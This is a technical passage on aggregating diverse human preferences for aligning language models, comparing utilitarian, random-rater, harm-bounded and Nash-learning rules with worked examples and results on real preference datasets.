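An ensemble can match every win share and still get the camps of raters wrong. In one population, half of the raters rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A. In another, half rank A over C over B and the other half rank B over C over A. Every win share is one half in both populations, so an ensemble cannot use win shares to distinguish them, even though the natural compromise is B in the first and C in the second.

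A developer who uses an ensemble of reward models must also decide how to combine their outputs when training the policy. The developer could average the rewards, which requires a common unit, or treat each model's ranking as a vote, which ignores strength of preference. The developer could instead train a separate policy for each reward model and let users choose between them. This avoids the need to combine rewards for matters of taste, but not where people care about the answers that others receive.

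### Explicit rules for combining individual raters

Another approach is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and combine them using an explicit rule. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) compare several such rules in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and they estimate the weights by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to that rater's choices. They treat the deployed model as choosing between two responses to each query.

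Their framework summarises a model by its impact vector,

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(p_z - \tfrac12)\big],$$

where $\alpha_z$ is the difference in features between the two responses to query $z$, and $p_z$ is the probability that the model picks the first. In plain terms, the vector records how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. Imagine that half of all queries offer a choice between answers that differ by one unit of brevity, and the other half between answers that differ by one unit of warmth. A model that always picks the briefer answer, and picks the warmer one 75% of the time, has an impact of 0.25 for brevity and 0.125 for warmth. A rater who gives brevity a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of −1 gets a welfare of 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

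Each rater's welfare is therefore a weighted sum of the same few numbers. The impact vectors that a model can achieve form a convex shape with flat sides. For many rules, finding the best model is then a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The table applies some of these rules to a single choice between A and B in the 70/30 example, with a coin toss between them as the zero point.

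| Rule | Probability of A | Welfare of a majority rater | Welfare of a minority rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Random rater | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.16 |
| Harm-bounded, floor of −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Harm-bounded, floor of 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule maximises average utility across raters, so it needs a common unit for their utilities. The experiments used rater noise as that unit, which gave more influence to raters who chose more consistently.

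The harm-bounded rule also maximises the average, but keeps every rater's welfare at or above a floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to the raters who would otherwise fall below it. Raising the floor as far as possible gives the max-min rule, which here means tossing a coin. Max-min gave 83% and 100% above, so different choices of zero have produced three policies from the same preferences. With many queries, the floor applies to a rater's overall welfare, so she can lose on some queries if she gains enough on others.

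The random-rater rule answers each query as a randomly drawn rater would. It requires no comparison between people, and raters can't gain by misreporting, because a rater's report matters only when the rule draws her. Developers also don't need to store a model for each rater. Under the paper's assumptions, one model with the right amount of randomness in its choices can give every rater the same expected welfare as the rule does, exactly or as closely as desired. But the rule ignores strength of preference, and its loss in average utility has no upper limit in the worst case. In the table, it does worse on average than a coin toss.

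Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that if queries are equally common in training and deployment, the pooled model has the same impact as answering each query by drawing one of its labelers and following her choice. If each rater's choices are also consistent, she gains nothing by misreporting. In the sleep example, by contrast, a rater can help A by marking C above B. The results differ because the policies use the scores differently. The model in Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof picks between two responses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so moving a vote from B to C only makes it more likely to choose an answer that the rater likes less. If a policy always writes the top-scoring response, she can gain by lowering the score of the closest rival to her favourite. Training with a small $\beta$ comes close to that second case.

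Raters might also manipulate their labels before anyone has estimated their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues address this with an estimator called Median-of-MLEs, which fits each rater's weights separately and takes the median. If five raters give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the fifth rater could exaggerate theirs to 50 and raise the average from 3 to 12, but the median would stay at 3. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the method as approximately strategyproof, meaning that a rater can gain only a little by misreporting. Because the median doesn't depend on how extreme a weight is, it also doesn't reflect the strength of a minority's preference when they really do care ten times as much.

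### Findings on real preference data

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the rules to four sets of human choices. People had chosen between patients for a kidney transplant, recipients of donated food, groups of characters in trolley problems, and responses from language models. The table shows how much average welfare the random-rater rule lost relative to the utilitarian optimum.

| Dataset | Average majority margin (higher means more agreement) | Welfare lost by the random-rater rule |
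|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment (language-model responses) | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine (trolley problems) | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The losses are substantial but far from the worst case, in which they have no limit. The worst case requires a few people to care intensely about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes, and the researchers didn't find this pattern in any of the four datasets. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good but differed over how much each one mattered.

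Community Alignment, the dataset closest to RLHF, contains more than 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. The researchers kept the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons. Under the utilitarian rule, pooled training and the random-rater rule, some annotators did worse than they would have with a coin toss. Harm floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from accommodating a small number of people.

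Those few may have unusual preferences, or their preferences may be poorly estimated. The researchers reduced each response to 15 features and had about 57 comparisons per annotator, and the fitted preferences predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. A floor protects raters according to their estimated preferences, so errors in the estimates could make outcomes worse for everyone else without helping anyone. The framework also assumes that the features stay fixed during training and that developers know which queries the model will receive. Developers would need rater identifiers and dozens of choices from each person, far more than most preference datasets record.

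### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy without giving responses scores. It starts with a preference model, a network that reads two responses together and predicts how often raters prefer the first. Because this network makes a separate prediction for each pair, it can represent a majority cycle. Training the network requires only the usual anonymous comparisons.

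Training then takes the form of a game between two policies. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its response. The aim is to find

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big],$$

the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Both players face the same game, so this policy wins at least half the time against any other. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s that returns a probability for each option. Their proof assumes that raters who are indifferent choose at random.

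In the majority cycle from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities with which a policy writes the three responses. Against an opponent that always writes A, the policy wins with C and loses with B, so it does at least as well as the opponent only if $c \ge b$. The condition is $a \ge c$ against an opponent that always writes B, and $b \ge a$ against one that always writes C. All three conditions hold only if the policy writes each response a third of the time.

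When the margins in a three-way cycle differ, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A beats B with 80% of the vote, and B beats C and C beats A with 60% each, the policy produces C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each.

In the five-rater example, A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, so a policy that always writes A beats every other policy, and the rule gives A a probability of 1. Removing C or adding copies of it makes no difference, because A still wins every contest. The rule gives each person one vote and needs no common unit, but here the two raters who want detail would get the brief answer every time.

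Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended prompts, such as a request to summarise the French Revolution, may rarely have a single response that beats all others. The policy can then spread its probability over a group of good summaries. A maximal lottery always stays within what voting theorists call the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every option outside it.

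Maura-Rivero and colleagues used self-play preference optimisation, which samples several responses from the current policy and rewards each one with its average win share against the others. This is a Borda score, but the competing responses change as the policy improves. In the five-rater example, A has the highest score once the policy produces C less than a fifth of the time.

They tested this on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model by asking it for its favourite colour and training it on 2,048 simulated comparisons. With the five-rater pattern, RLHF almost always gave the colour corresponding to B, and self-play almost always gave the majority's choice. With the three-way cycle, self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. The experiment confirms the theory in a very easy setting, with three possible answers and exact win shares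 instead of a learned preference model.

The paper doesn't report measurements of training compute, but comparing eight sampled responses with each other takes 28 calls to a preference model, each processing two texts, whereas a reward model would score eight texts. The self-play algorithm also returns a mixture of the policies from all its rounds, which would take a lot of storage for a large model.

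Maura-Rivero and colleagues review experiments on summarisation, a more realistic task. Munos and colleagues found that preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did, and that their Nash method outperformed an RLHF baseline. Calandriello and colleagues reported a similar advantage for a related method, Online IPO. In both cases, a single language model judged the final summaries, so these experiments can show that the summaries improved, but not that the methods treat people who disagree more fairly.

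The main theoretical argument for Nash learning is its guarantee on distortion, the worst-case loss of average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion possible with one comparison per rater, which is about $\eta/2$ when raters choose reliably. The guarantee holds for any reference model, any limit on the KL divergence and any way of choosing which responses to compare. RLHF has no such guarantee. The KL-limited version requires both players in the game to stay near the reference model.

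Nash learning gets the 70/30 example wrong even with the best possible guarantee. A narrowly wins the pooled vote, so Nash learning always produces A, although B has the higher average utility.
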